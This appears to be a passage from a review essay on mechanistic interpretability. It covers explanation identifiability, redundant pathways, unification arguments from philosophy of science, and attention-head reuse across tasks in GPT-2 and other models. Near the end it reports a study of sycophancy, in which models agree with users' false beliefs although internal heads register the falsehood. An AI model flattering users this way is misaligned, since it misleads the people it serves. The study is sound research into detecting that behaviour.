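*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a general framework for deciding what such a constraint achieves. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They found apparently significant activity in its brain because they had made thousands of comparisons without correcting for how many they made.

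The paper reports similar artefacts in neural networks. In one test, simple classifiers trained on the activations of BERT, an older language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on copies of BERT with random weights.

The framework treats an explanation as a simpler stand-in for the network, which a researcher uses to predict the answers to questions about it. The researcher has to specify three things:

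- the *queries*, a distribution $\mu$ over questions such as "What will the output be if this head's output is zero?";
- the *admissible explanations*, meaning the candidates that the researcher is willing to consider, such as all circuits or all linear classifiers;
- the *discrepancy* $D$, a measure of how far an explanation's answer is from the network's.

If $q(N)$ is the network's answer to a query $q$ and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that explanation $e$ predicts, the expected error is

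$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D\big(q(N),\, S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

The best explanations are those with the lowest error. An explanation is *identifiable* if it is the only one with that error, ignoring differences the researcher declared harmless in advance. If several tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of choosing one arbitrarily.

Familiar tests fit this scheme. In a faithfulness test, for example, the admissible explanations are circuits, and the query is the ablation of everything outside the circuit.

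*Dead Salmons* gives two reasons why several explanations can fit equally well. The first is *underspecification*, where the data are compatible with many models, as when several classifiers fit the same activations. The main remedy is to restrict the candidates, for instance by penalising complexity. The second is *overdetermination*, which arises from redundant pathways. The main remedy is to ask more discriminating questions, usually through more targeted interventions.

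### A network with two copies

The paper illustrates overdetermination with a very small network. It has one input, $X$, which is 0 or 1, and two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, which both copy $X$. The output $Y$ is 1 if at least one of the nodes is 1, so $Y$ always equals $X$.

There are four candidate circuits: the empty circuit, $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A,B\}$. A researcher tests each by setting the nodes outside it to 0. The empty circuit always outputs 0, so it is wrong whenever $X$ is 1. The other three are always right. $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ tie for the smallest correct circuit, and no neutral rule can choose between them, because swapping the two nodes would leave the network unchanged.

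The paper's example has one output, $Y$. The four consistency rules can be tested by adding a second output, $Z$, that equals $A$, though this analysis of $Z$ is not from the paper. The tasks are now to explain $Y$ and to explain $Z$. The circuits $\{A\}$ and $\{A,B\}$ are acceptable for $Z$, but $\{B\}$ is not, because $Z$ is always 0 when $A$ is 0. With three acceptable circuits for $Y$ and two for $Z$, there are six pairs.

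The one-role rule removes none of the pairs, because each node has the role "copies $X$" wherever it appears. The one-circuit rule leaves two pairs, one that uses $\{A\}$ for both outputs and one that uses $\{A,B\}$ for both, so it excludes $\{B\}$ as an explanation of $Y$. The economy rule leaves only the pair that uses $\{A\}$ for both outputs. That pair has one component and one role, while every other pair has two components and one role, so the result is the same for any value of $\lambda$.

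The second task apparently reduces the three explanations of $Y$ to one, as the argument implied it would, but the remaining explanation is wrong. The table shows what happens to $Y$ when a researcher changes one node but not the other.

| Intervention | Actual $Y$ | $\{A\}$ predicts | $\{B\}$ predicts | $\{A,B\}$ predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X=1$, set $A$ to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $X=0$, set $A$ to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
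| $X=1$, set $B$ to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $X=0$, set $B$ to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Setting $A$ to 0 when $X$ is 1 leaves $Y$ at 1, because $B$ is still 1. If $A$ alone produced $Y$, then $Y$ would become 0, so this intervention refutes $\{A\}$, the explanation that the economy rule selected. It doesn't refute $\{B\}$, which the rule had excluded, though other interventions do. Only $\{A,B\}$ predicts $Y$ correctly every time. *Dead Salmons* reaches the same conclusion for the network with one output.

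After $Z$ was added, the economy rule chose $A$ over $B$ because $A$ is also used to compute $Z$. But $A$'s role in computing $Z$ is not evidence about how the network computes $Y$, to which $A$ and $B$ still contribute equally.

The one-circuit rule also rejects the correct pair of explanations. The network computes $Y$ from $A$ and $B$, and $Z$ from $A$ alone, so the two circuits differ. The one-role rule kept this pair because it excluded nothing. A researcher who followed the one-circuit rule after running all the interventions would have to use $\{A,B\}$ for both outputs, and so include $B$ in the explanation of $Z$ even though $B$ has no effect on $Z$.

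The transfer rule gives a better result, but only if someone runs the experiment. In the explanation of $Z$, $A$ alone carries the input to the output. If the explanation of $Y$ is the same, then setting $A$ to 0 should switch off both outputs when $X$ is 1. Only $Z$ switches off, so the researcher learns that something else contributes to $Y$. Comparing the explanations without running the experiment would not have revealed this, because using $\{A\}$ to explain both outputs is consistent.

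### Which remedy a second task supplies

In the framework's terms, the one-role, one-circuit and economy rules restrict the candidates by limiting which combinations of explanations a researcher will consider. They add no queries about task 1. The second task does add queries, and in the example, queries about $Z$ show that $B$ cannot produce $Z$. But this result affects the explanation of $Y$ only if the researcher assumes a rule that ties the two explanations together.

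The transfer rule can supply the other remedy, more questions, because it turns an explanation of one task into predictions about interventions on another. Testing those predictions adds queries about task 1 itself.

These remedies carry different risks. *Dead Salmons* shows that if at least one candidate answers every possible query correctly, adding queries can only shrink the set of candidates with no errors and will never remove one that is always right. Restricting the candidates, however, can exclude the correct explanation, as the one-circuit rule did in the example, and the explanations that remain may still pass all the original tests. The paper accepts such restrictions as long as researchers report them, so that readers can treat them as assumptions rather than findings.

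A second task can still help researchers decide which tests to run. In the two-copy network, the interventions that separate the candidates are easy to identify. In a large network, redundant pathways may be active on only some prompts, and the paper describes finding the right interventions as an open problem. An explanation of another task at least suggests which components to change and what should happen as a result. Passing these tests would not prove that an explanation is unique, because a rival could pass them too.

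If a consistency rule eliminates half of the candidate explanations in a trained network, a researcher should also check what fraction it eliminates in the same network with random weights. If the fractions are about the same, the rule is not detecting anything the network learned in training.

### The case from unification

The best philosophical case for wanting more than the one-role rule, despite these risks, comes from the view that to explain things is to unify them. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, developed this view with the example of the kinetic theory of gases, according to which a gas is a collection of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. One can derive the Boyle-Charles law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, from this theory.

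Friedman argues that the theory would add nothing to our understanding if it did nothing else, because it would only replace one brute fact with another. But it also explains how fast gases diffuse and how much heat it takes to warm them, and the laws of mechanics also explain the orbits of planets and the motion of falling bodies. Several facts that people had to accept separately now follow from one. For Friedman, this reduction is the essence of scientific explanation, and the understanding it provides is "global rather than local".

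A circuit that explains a single task looks unimpressive by this standard. Wang and colleagues' work replaced one unexplained fact, that GPT-2 small picks the right name, with 26 heads that each had an unexplained role. If the same heads and roles also accounted for ten other behaviours, the number of independent facts would go down instead of up. On Friedman's view, that would make the explanation better, not just more widely applicable.

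Friedman noticed that counting facts is difficult because anyone can join four laws with "and" and call the result one law. He therefore counts a statement as several if it splits into parts that people could have sufficient grounds for accepting separately. The same test would prevent a researcher from counting only one role for a head that "copies names on some prompts and suppresses colours on others". This description counts as two roles because evidence for either half would not be evidence for the other.

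The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed counting patterns of argument instead of facts. In *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure* (1989), which expands an account he published in 1981, he argues that explanations should be judged as a set rather than one at a time. The best set derives as many conclusions as possible from as few patterns as possible, using the same patterns "again and again". The patterns must also be *stringent*, meaning that they restrict what can count as an instance of them. Otherwise a pattern that fits any argument would win. Kitcher doesn't say how to weigh these criteria against each other, and he accepts that this may sometimes leave the best set undetermined. The economy rule likewise doesn't specify how to set $\lambda$.

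Kitcher's demand for stringency is a reason to reject roles as vague as "passes on information", however economical they are. He also forbids using a pattern selectively. For example, he calls it incoherent to explain the path of Mars with one kind of derivation, admit that the same kind yields the path of Venus, and deny that it explains the path of Venus. Similarly, if a researcher says that a head contributes to one task by copying, and finds that copying would account equally well for its contribution to a second task, the researcher needs a reason to give it a different role there. This supports the one-role rule as a default, but it doesn't support keeping the role when evidence from the second task contradicts it.

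Kitcher's examples also show why a complete account of one case can miss the general explanation. In a certain city, about 1.04 boys are born for every girl, decade after decade. Someone could, in principle, trace the biological history of every birth. Kitcher argues that the better explanation is that natural selection favours equal numbers of men and women at reproductive age, and more boys than girls die before reaching it. This explanation applies to human populations generally, and the details of individual births would obscure it. A list of a thousand edges for one task may obscure a general mechanism in the same way.

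### Unified but wrong

Critics of Kitcher object that a set of explanations can be highly unified and still get the causes wrong. The standard test case is a flagpole and its shadow. Given the sun's position, one can calculate the shadow's length from the pole's height, or the pole's height from the shadow's length. Only the first calculation explains anything, because the pole causes the shadow.

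Kitcher tried to derive this difference from unification alone, in an argument summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*. We already explain the dimensions of things, including flagpoles, by how they came into being and what has happened to them since. Adding a second pattern that derives dimensions from shadows would be redundant, because it would give us no new conclusions. Using it instead of the first would lose many conclusions, since plenty of objects cast no suitable shadow.

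The economy rule rejected $\{B\}$ by the same reasoning. $A$ accounts for both $Y$ and $Z$, and $B$ accounts only for $Y$, so $B$ seems redundant. This reasoning is right about shadows, which don't cause the height of flagpoles, but wrong about $B$, which helps cause $Y$. We can distinguish the two cases by intervening, but not by counting patterns. Lengthening a shadow by moving a lamp has no effect on the flagpole, whereas setting $B$ to 1 when $X$ is 0 changes $Y$.

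Barnes (1992) argued that Kitcher's theory cannot account for the direction of explanation. The encyclopedia illustrates this with the solar system. Newton's laws let an astronomer calculate the planets' future positions from their present ones, or the reverse. Both calculations use the same laws and the same sort of information, so they are equally unified, but we ordinarily think only the first is an explanation. Kitcher can't reply that there is no distinction between them in fundamental physics, because he wanted to recover our ordinary causal judgements.

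This problem hardly arises for circuits, because a transformer computes its layers in a fixed order. A head in layer 10 cannot produce the output of a head in layer 2 on the same pass. More generally, though, economy cannot replace evidence about causes. Researchers can readily get that evidence because they can change any component of a network.

Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, goes further and argues that unification is neither necessary nor sufficient for explanation. One of his arguments is that Kitcher's criteria can't exclude a trivial kind of unification. Any set of patterns can be replaced with patterns that derive the same conclusions from themselves, such as "this object is bigger than the moon, therefore this object is bigger than the moon". The new set has as many conclusions, no more patterns, and patterns that are at least as stringent, so it is just as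 unified by Kitcher's criteria, yet it explains nothing. Kitcher had proposed a condition to exclude such cases, but Gijsbers shows that some of them satisfy it. He adds that a rival theory by Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert avoids the problem, because it bases unification on deriving many facts from few premises, and deriving a fact from itself saves no premises.

Gijsbers does leave unification one function, as a possible reason to believe the claims an explanation relies on. This is a more defensible basis for the consistency requirement than the idea that unity makes an explanation correct. If one set of roles fits many tasks, that may be evidence that the roles are real. The strength of this evidence depends on how often trained networks reuse their components and keep their roles fixed. If a network nearly always did both, an explanation that gave a head a new role for every task would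 be suspect from the start. But the most economical explanation would often be incomplete in a network full of duplicate pathways like $A$ and $B$.

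## When a second task rules out a reading of a component

In the best-known test of the argument from shared components, Merullo and colleagues worked out a language model's circuits for two tasks, one whose answers are names and one whose answers are colours. They found that the two circuits consist largely of the same attention heads. A description of a shared head's role that mentions names can therefore fail on the colour task.

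### Naming the colour of an object

The second task, *Colored Objects*, comes from BIG-Bench, a public collection of tests for language models. Each prompt lists three household objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. A solved example about other objects comes first to show the model that it should answer with a colour. Merullo and colleagues simplified the original test and generated 1,000 prompts from 17 kinds of object and eight colours.

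GPT-2 small did badly on these prompts, so the experiments used GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. It always answered with one of the three listed colours but was right only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three. On the indirect object task, the model preferred the right name on every prompt.

Before turning to colours, they repeated Wang and colleagues' analysis of the indirect object task on GPT-2 Medium and found the same kinds of heads. The main difference was in the negative mover heads. In GPT-2 small, these heads lower the score of the right name. GPT-2 Medium has only one, which attends to the second "Robert" and lowers the score of "Robert". This helps the model because "Robert" is the wrong answer. By their measure, this head was the most important in the circuit.

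### The circuit for colours

They then searched for the colour circuit by path patching, using pairs of prompts that differed only in which object the question asked about. They worked backwards from the answer and, like Wang and colleagues, patched only attention heads. The circuit they found has three steps:

1. **Duplicate detection.** The question repeats a word from the list, such as "pencil". At the second "pencil", duplicate token heads and induction heads attend back to the first one or to the word after it.
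2. **Content gathering.** At the last position, three *content gatherer heads* attend to the question, mostly to "pencil". What they write goes into the queries of the mover heads and draws their attention towards the right colour.
3. **Copying.** Mover heads at the last position attend to the three colour words and raise the scores of the words they attend to. Two of these heads accounted for 28% and 13% of the logit difference.

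To check the second step, the researchers stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, close to chance. Doing the same to three random heads from the same layers left it at 49.9% on average.

The colour task's first and last steps use mostly the same heads as the indirect object task. In the middle step, the colour task uses content gatherers, while the indirect object task uses inhibition heads, which steer the movers away from the wrong name. Merullo and colleagues kept the 2% of heads that mattered most at each stage, which gave 32 heads across the two circuits. Of these, 25 (78%) were in both. The other seven were three content gatherers, found only in the colour circuit, and three inhibition heads and the negative mover, found only in the indirect object circuit.

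This figure is probably high for a pair of tasks. The team picked Colored Objects because it seemed to need a similar strategy, and the circuits for two less similar tasks shared much less with the name and colour circuits. One task was to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. MLP blocks do most of the computation for this task, and of the 18 components in its circuit, three were also in the name circuit and four in the colour circuit. The other task was to name a country's capital. Four of the 16 components in its circuit were in both the name and colour circuits, and all four were mover heads.

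Reuse also occurs in other models, but it can't always narrow explanations. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) selected eight heads in Pythia-410M by their effect on prompts made of repeated letters. They then asked the model, in plain English, which of two states more reports supported. Ablating the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets. The same heads evidently matter for both kinds of prompt, but the experiment doesn't determine what each head does, so it provides no account of a head's role that the second task could contradict.

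### Which readings the colours rule out

Merullo and colleagues present their result as evidence that models reuse their parts. It also helps rule out one reading of the mover heads, though they don't say so. On the name prompts, a mover head might be copying people's names or whatever token it attends to. Both readings imply that attending to "Matthew" raises the score of "Matthew", but only the second implies that attending to "blue" raises the score of "blue". On the colour prompts, the more attention a mover head paid to a colour word, the more strongly it promoted that word. If each head has one role, this finding rules out "copies people's names" for the mover heads that the two circuits share. One could still propose "copies names or colours", and whether to allow that depends on whether components do have one role.

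The capitals task also rules out the reading that the four mover heads it shares with the other two tasks simply copy the token they attend to. After "The capital of France is", these heads attend to "France" but promote "Paris". Merullo and colleagues found that the heads depend on MLP blocks, mostly in early layers, that build up the representation at "France". A role that fits all three tasks is passing on information from the position the heads attend to, which amounts to copying when the information is the word itself.

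| Possible role of the four heads | Names | Colours | Capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies people's names | fits | fails | fails |
| Copies the token it attends to | fits | fits | fails |
| Passes on information from the position it attends to | fits | fits | fits |

The remaining role is also the vaguest. Every attention head passes on information from another position by design, so a description of the role must also specify which information the head selects.

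On the name prompts, the inhibition heads attend to the second "Robert", which is a repeated word. They might steer the movers away from repeated tokens only, or away from any token the inhibition heads attend to. On the colour prompts, they attend to the three listed colours, which don't have to be repeats, and to the answer in the solved example, so they don't need a repetition to attend to a word.

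This describes only half of the heads' role, because it doesn't explain what they do to the movers. On unaltered colour prompts, the heads did nothing useful. They spread their attention over right and wrong colours alike, and patching in their output from another prompt improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%. The researchers had to intervene to find out whether the heads could steer the movers on this task.

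### Redirecting four heads

At the last position, Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Redirecting only the negative mover raised accuracy to 78.1%, and redirecting only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%.

The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers used the right answer to decide where the inhibition heads should attend. The effect on the mover heads is better evidence, and measuring it is the kind of test the transfer rule requires. If the inhibition heads steer the movers as they do on the name task, redirecting the inhibition heads should make the movers attend less to the wrong colours and contribute more to the right answer. On the 496 prompts that the model had already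 got right, the movers' attention to wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%, and their contribution to the logit difference roughly tripled.

The result counts against the idea that the inhibition heads can only suppress repeated words, and against the idea that the model copies colours through a mechanism that doesn't depend on those heads. In either case, making the heads attend to colours that had not been repeated should have had little effect.

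Several other accounts would have predicted much the same result:

- The negative mover lowers the score of whatever it attends to. This alone explains the rise to 78.1%, which is therefore no evidence of a link between the inhibition heads and the movers.
- The inhibition heads might lower the scores of the wrong colours directly. One of the three does this to some extent. Merullo and colleagues judged the effect too small to explain the gain, and it would not explain why the movers' attention shifted.
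- The inhibition heads might send the movers either the word to avoid or its position. Each would turn the movers away from the wrong colours.

The intervention's result is also consistent with the claim that the model solves the colour task without help from its inhibition heads. It showed that the connection from these heads to the mover heads works on colour prompts when researchers supply the right signal, but in normal operation the signal is too noisy to help. An explanation of the colour task can therefore still leave out the inhibition heads.

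### What the inhibition heads send

A follow-up on GPT-2 small helps to decide between the word and its position. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, broke up each inhibition head's combined value and output matrix $W$ into a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each piece responds to one direction in the residual stream and writes along another, with strength $s_i$. For each inhibition head, one or two pieces were a far better match than the rest for what a mover head's queries and keys respond to.

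The team then replaced an inhibition head's entire output with a vector along one of these directions. Scaling the vector one way made the mover attend less to the first name in the sentence, and scaling it the other way made it attend less to the second, whichever name was the right answer. The vector came from the head's weights, so it contained no information about the names in the prompt or which of them was repeated. This suggests that the movers use these heads' output mainly to determine which position to skip.

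A third task extended the result beyond pairs of names. In the *Laundry List* task, the prompt lists several objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. Setting the output of three inhibition heads according to the position of the right answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86% on three-object lists. With about ten objects or more, the regions of the signal that stood for different positions began to break up, and the intervention helped less.

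"Inhibits duplicated tokens" thus combines a claim about when the heads act with a claim about what they send. The claim about what they send is wrong, or at least too narrow. The claim about when they act may often be right, because on ordinary web text these heads were active mainly in lists and other places where a writer should avoid repetition.

### Prompts that repeat both names

A small change to the first task can test an explanation as strictly as a new task can. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) added a sentence to the usual prompts so that both names occurred twice, as in "Matthew and Robert had fun at the school. Matthew was happy. Robert gave a ring to". In another version, the correct name occurred three times. Wang and colleagues' circuit supposedly finds the repeated name, suppresses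 it and outputs the other one. That procedure should fail on these prompts.

GPT-2 small still preferred the right name about 89% of the time when both names occurred twice. The surprise was that the original circuit did better than the full model, as these average logit differences show:

| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the wrong name repeated | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
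| Both names twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Right name three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits. Ablating everything outside the original circuit removes the paths from the second "Matthew" to the duplicate token heads but keeps the path from the second "Robert". The isolated circuit therefore has a cue about which name to suppress that the full model lacks.

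When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits on the new prompts, they found the same 26 heads in the same classes, with only 10 added connections for the second "Matthew" and another 10 for the third. The heads' roles carried over, but the three-step algorithm meant to connect them did not fully carry over, because it has no way to choose between two repeated names. In the full model, one inhibition head divided its attention about equally between the two names, but two others attended mostly to "Robert". The description "attends to the most recent repeated name" would fit those two heads on both kinds of prompt, though Nainani and colleagues did not test this. They traced part of the choice between names to an early head that attends more to whichever name comes first.

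These prompts also test whether the model simply counts names, as Chen and colleagues' three-edge circuit may do. Counting would give no preference when both names occur twice, and the wrong name when the right one occurs three times. The full model preferred the right name on average in both cases, so counting can't fully explain its behavior, although its preference weakened as the right name became more frequent.

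Even if the same heads appear on every kind of prompt, they may work together in different ways. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a circuit for each prompt separately. For every head, they looked for the few signals from earlier components whose removal would stop it from attending where it did. In GPT-2, the circuits fell into clusters that depended heavily on the order of the names, and heads received different signals in different clusters. When they varied the language instead, the components recurred but the signals were often specific to one language. So a head can still act as a copier while the reason it attends to the right word changes from prompt to prompt.

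### A negative head on ordinary text

Another way to test a component's role is to observe it on all kinds of text instead of one narrow task. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) did this for one of the two negative name movers in GPT-2 small, using an open recreation of the model's training data. Wang and colleagues had described this head as lowering the scores of names.

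McDougall and colleagues concluded that the head's role is not specific to names. If earlier layers predict a word that already occurs in the text, the head attends back to that word and lowers its score, which they call *copy suppression*. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers may predict "love" again, and suppressing it makes "war" more likely.

They tested this reading by removing everything the head does except copy suppression. The share of the head's effect that remains is

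$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{CS}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{mean}}}$$

Here $\overline{D}$ is the average KL divergence, which measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the normal ones. $\overline{D}_{\text{CS}}$ is the divergence when only copy suppression is left, and $\overline{D}_{\text{mean}}$ is the divergence when the head's direct effect is replaced with its average. The result was 76.9%.

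Researchers had also seen heads that seemed to have a different function. When a sequence of random tokens repeats, these heads lower the score of the token that came next the first time, whereas induction heads raise it. McDougall and colleagues found that heads with a high score on this test tended to suppress copying on the name prompts too, and the head they studied ranked first in GPT-2 small on both. Copy suppression describes what the head does on both tasks, while a label specific to names or to repeated sequences fits only one, because the random sequences contain no names and the name prompts contain no sequence to continue.

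The new role also helps explain why the logit difference barely fell when Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers. Without the movers, the negative heads have less copying to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation to the two negative heads.

The account leaves about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained and doesn't predict exactly when or how strongly the head will act. It also may not fit every head with a similar label. The negative mover in GPT-2 Medium attends to "Robert" while the other movers promote "Matthew", but a head that suppressed the copied word should attend to "Matthew".

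### Numbers and months

*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) used three tasks that are much more alike. GPT-2 small had to continue a sequence of numerals, number words or months. Each sequence was spread over several short sentences, such as statements of when different people were born. Removing any one of four attention heads from the circuit lowered performance by more than 25% on all three tasks.

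One of these heads, in layer 9, seemed to produce the next item in the sequence. Lan and colleagues adapted Wang and colleagues' copying test to check whether the head, given a number, put the next number among the five highest-scoring tokens. It did so for 87% of numerals and 91% of number words. But the head did not turn a month into the next month. Given "February", it produced "third". It gave this kind of output for 31% of months, and no other head did so for any month.

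The results on numerals fit "outputs the next item" and "outputs the next number or rank" equally well. The results on months count against the first reading. Yet removing the head lowered performance on months by 43%, so it must contribute something to that task. The head may supply a rank that the MLP block in the same layer turns into a month. This fits the finding that the model usually doesn't favour the right answer until after that block, but Lan and colleagues did not test it directly.

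They had built each circuit to keep at least 80% of the model's performance, and they also ran each one on the other tasks. The number-word circuit met this standard on all three tasks, with 87% on numerals, 81% on number words and 104% on months. The numeral circuit kept only 48% on number words, and the month circuit only 44% on numerals. The one-circuit rule would therefore accept the number-word circuit and reject the other two. But the numeral circuit is almost a subset of the number-word circuit, and may lack only parts that numerals don't need. If so, the rule would favour a circuit with surplus parts over a more precise one.

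### When the role recurs in other heads

All these comparisons depend on finding the same head in two circuits, which may be harder in larger models. Merullo and colleagues repeated the first stage of path patching in GPT-2 Large, which has 720 heads, and GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200. For each task, they listed the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the answer. The name and colour tasks shared five of these heads, all movers, in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL.

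This was a preliminary check, and a head that ranked third on one task and eleventh on the other would not have counted as shared. The heads' functions were more stable across tasks than their rankings. Of the ten heads that mattered most for names in GPT-2 XL, four also acted as movers on the colour prompts and one as a negative mover, although other heads influenced the answer more. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more paths through it, so two tasks are less likely to depend on exactly the same heads.

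If two circuits share a role but no heads, the loophole described earlier applies, and neither the one-role rule nor the transfer rule excludes anything. The one-circuit rule would exclude the pair, which would be a mistake if the model has separate movers for names and colours. Under the economy rule, the repeated role would count in the pair's favour, but the extra heads would not.

Researchers can still test a component's proposed role outside the circuit where they found it, as Merullo and colleagues did in GPT-2 XL. If a head that copies names in one task also copies colours when it attends to them, "copies people's names" is the wrong description of the head, even if the head hardly affects the colour task. This result narrows the possible explanations of the first task even if the two tasks don't share a circuit. It doesn't constrain an explanation of the colour task that leaves the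 head out.

A weaker requirement could apply to kinds of heads. Researchers could agree on one test for movers, such as Wang and colleagues' copying test extended to all sorts of words, and require every head with that label to pass it in any task and any model. Lan and colleagues took a step in this direction when they found heads in the much larger Llama-2-7B with attention patterns like those of the sequence heads in GPT-2 small. One of them also passed the next-number test far more often than the average head. A common test would keep the labels consistent, but it could not show which of several movers a model relies on for a given task.

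## How shared components are measured in language models

Premise 2 is that the same components serve several tasks. The name and colour circuits in GPT-2 Medium share most of their heads, which seems to confirm this. But such a count depends on which units researchers choose, how they search for circuits, and how much overlap any two tasks would show. A shared head might reflect something the two tasks have in common, or it might matter for almost any prompt.

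### Four measures of sharing

The simplest measure counts *shared nodes*, the components that appear in both circuits. Researchers usually report it as the Jaccard index of the two sets $C_A$ and $C_B$:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|C_A \cap C_B|}{|C_A \cup C_B|}$$

In GPT-2 Medium, the name circuit has 29 heads and the colour circuit has 28. They share 25, so together they contain $29 + 28 - 25 = 32$ different heads, and the Jaccard index is 25/32, or 78%. Dividing by the size of one circuit gives higher figures, 86% for the name circuit and 89% for the colour circuit. The two measures differ more when one circuit is much larger than the other. If a circuit of ten heads lies entirely inside a circuit of 100, the shared heads make up 100% of the smaller circuit, but the Jaccard index is 10%.

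Counting *shared edges* is usually stricter than counting shared nodes. Two circuits can have the same four nodes but no edges in common, for example if one connects head 1 to head 3 and head 2 to head 4, while the other connects head 1 to head 4 and head 2 to head 3. Edge overlap therefore gives some information about how components work together that node overlap doesn't. Both measures count an essential node or edge the same as a marginal one.

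*Cross-task faithfulness* measures how well one task's circuit performs another task. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, used a version of the score that Hanna and colleagues had introduced in 2024. For each prompt of task A, they prepared a corrupted prompt with a different right answer. They then ran the model on the original prompt, but gave every edge outside B's circuit its value from the corrupted one. Let $m$ be the model's score on the original prompt (the logit difference, for example), $\tilde{m}$ its score on the corrupted prompt, and $m_B$ its score in the mixed run. Averaged over prompts, the faithfulness of B's circuit on task A is

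$$F(A,B) = \text{mean}\left[\frac{m_B - \tilde{m}}{m - \tilde{m}}\right]$$

If the logit difference is 4 on the original prompt and −4 on the corrupted one, and B's circuit brings it to 2, the circuit has recovered six of the eight units, and the score is 0.75. A high score means B's circuit contains most of what A needs. But the score can fall to zero when B's circuit lacks just one necessary component, so two circuits with a low score may still share components.

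*Cross-task ablation* works the other way round. The researcher removes B's circuit from the full model and records how far accuracy on task A falls. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, call this drop $\Delta_A^B$ and compare it with $\Delta_A^A$, the drop when they remove A's own circuit. With $n$ tasks, the *specificity gap* is

$$\text{gap}(A) = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

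A gap near zero means performance on task A drops as much when another task's circuit is removed as when task A's own circuit is removed.

Faithfulness and ablation tests can give different results. If a network has redundant pathways, the circuit for task B may be enough to perform task A, even though the network can also perform A without it.

A researcher can also ablate the first task's heads during the second task without finding a second circuit, as Li and colleagues did in Pythia-410M. They note that choosing new heads for the second task would have tested a different claim. This method can show that particular heads matter in both tasks, but not how much of the second task's mechanism they make up.

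### How much overlap to expect by chance

GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads. If someone drew 29 of them at random, and then 28 at random, the two sets would share about

$$\frac{29 \times 28}{384} \approx 2.1$$

heads, which is a Jaccard index of about 4%. Next to that, 25 shared heads look overwhelming.

The comparison underestimates how much unrelated circuits would overlap, because it assumes that every head is equally likely to end up in a circuit. Search methods tend to favour certain layers. If both circuits drew their heads from the same quarter of the layers, which contains 96 heads, they would share about 8.5 by chance. Some heads may also matter on almost any prompt. If there were 20 such heads and every circuit included them, two unrelated circuits of these sizes would share about 20.2 heads, only about five fewer than the observed 25.

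Both of these cases are hypothetical, and finding the true figure would require circuits for many unrelated tasks. Merullo and colleagues' circuits for years and capitals are somewhat reassuring because they shared only a few components with the name circuit. The name circuit therefore can't consist mainly of components that every task uses.

### Unrelated tasks as a baseline

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, used stricter baselines to study whether the heads involved in sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs, are the same heads that respond to false statements in general.

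For each task, he measured how much each head's output at the last token changed between two kinds of prompt. In the sycophancy prompts, a user expressed either a right or a wrong opinion about a trivia question. The other task's prompts contained true or false statements about different facts. He then listed the top $K$ heads for each task, where $K$ is the square root of the total number of heads, rounded up, so two random lists would be expected to share about one head. The two sets of prompts had no content in common, so a head could not appear on both lists merely by responding to a particular person or place.

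In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 attention heads, the two lists of 15 heads had 13 in common. Across twelve models from five companies, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the shared fraction ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%.

Pandey reports this fraction alongside the ratio to chance because the ratio grows with model size. The 13 shared heads in Gemma are 12 times the number expected by chance. In Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads, the lists of 72 heads have 57 in common. The fraction is smaller than in Gemma (79% compared with 87%), but the overlap is about 56 times the number expected by chance.

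Both tasks might simply favour the same layers, so he also compared the overlap with what results from randomly reshuffling components within each layer. In the eight models where this test was feasible, fewer than one reshuffling in 10,000 would produce as much overlap.

Pandey's most useful comparison is with unrelated tasks. Prompts that differed in sentiment or topic gave overlaps of four to seven times chance. In Gemma-2-2B, when he replaced the true and false statements with a question-answering task that still involved judging correctness, 13 of 15 heads were shared. When the task no longer involved judging correctness, only five were. A realistic baseline for this model is therefore about five heads, rather than the roughly one expected by chance. The overlap between sycophancy and falsehood is well above this baseline. But when he told the model to assert something false, the overlap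 was close to it, as the most important heads included only six of the 15 for sycophancy, or 5.5 times chance. In Qwen3-8B, the same comparison gave 25 of 34.

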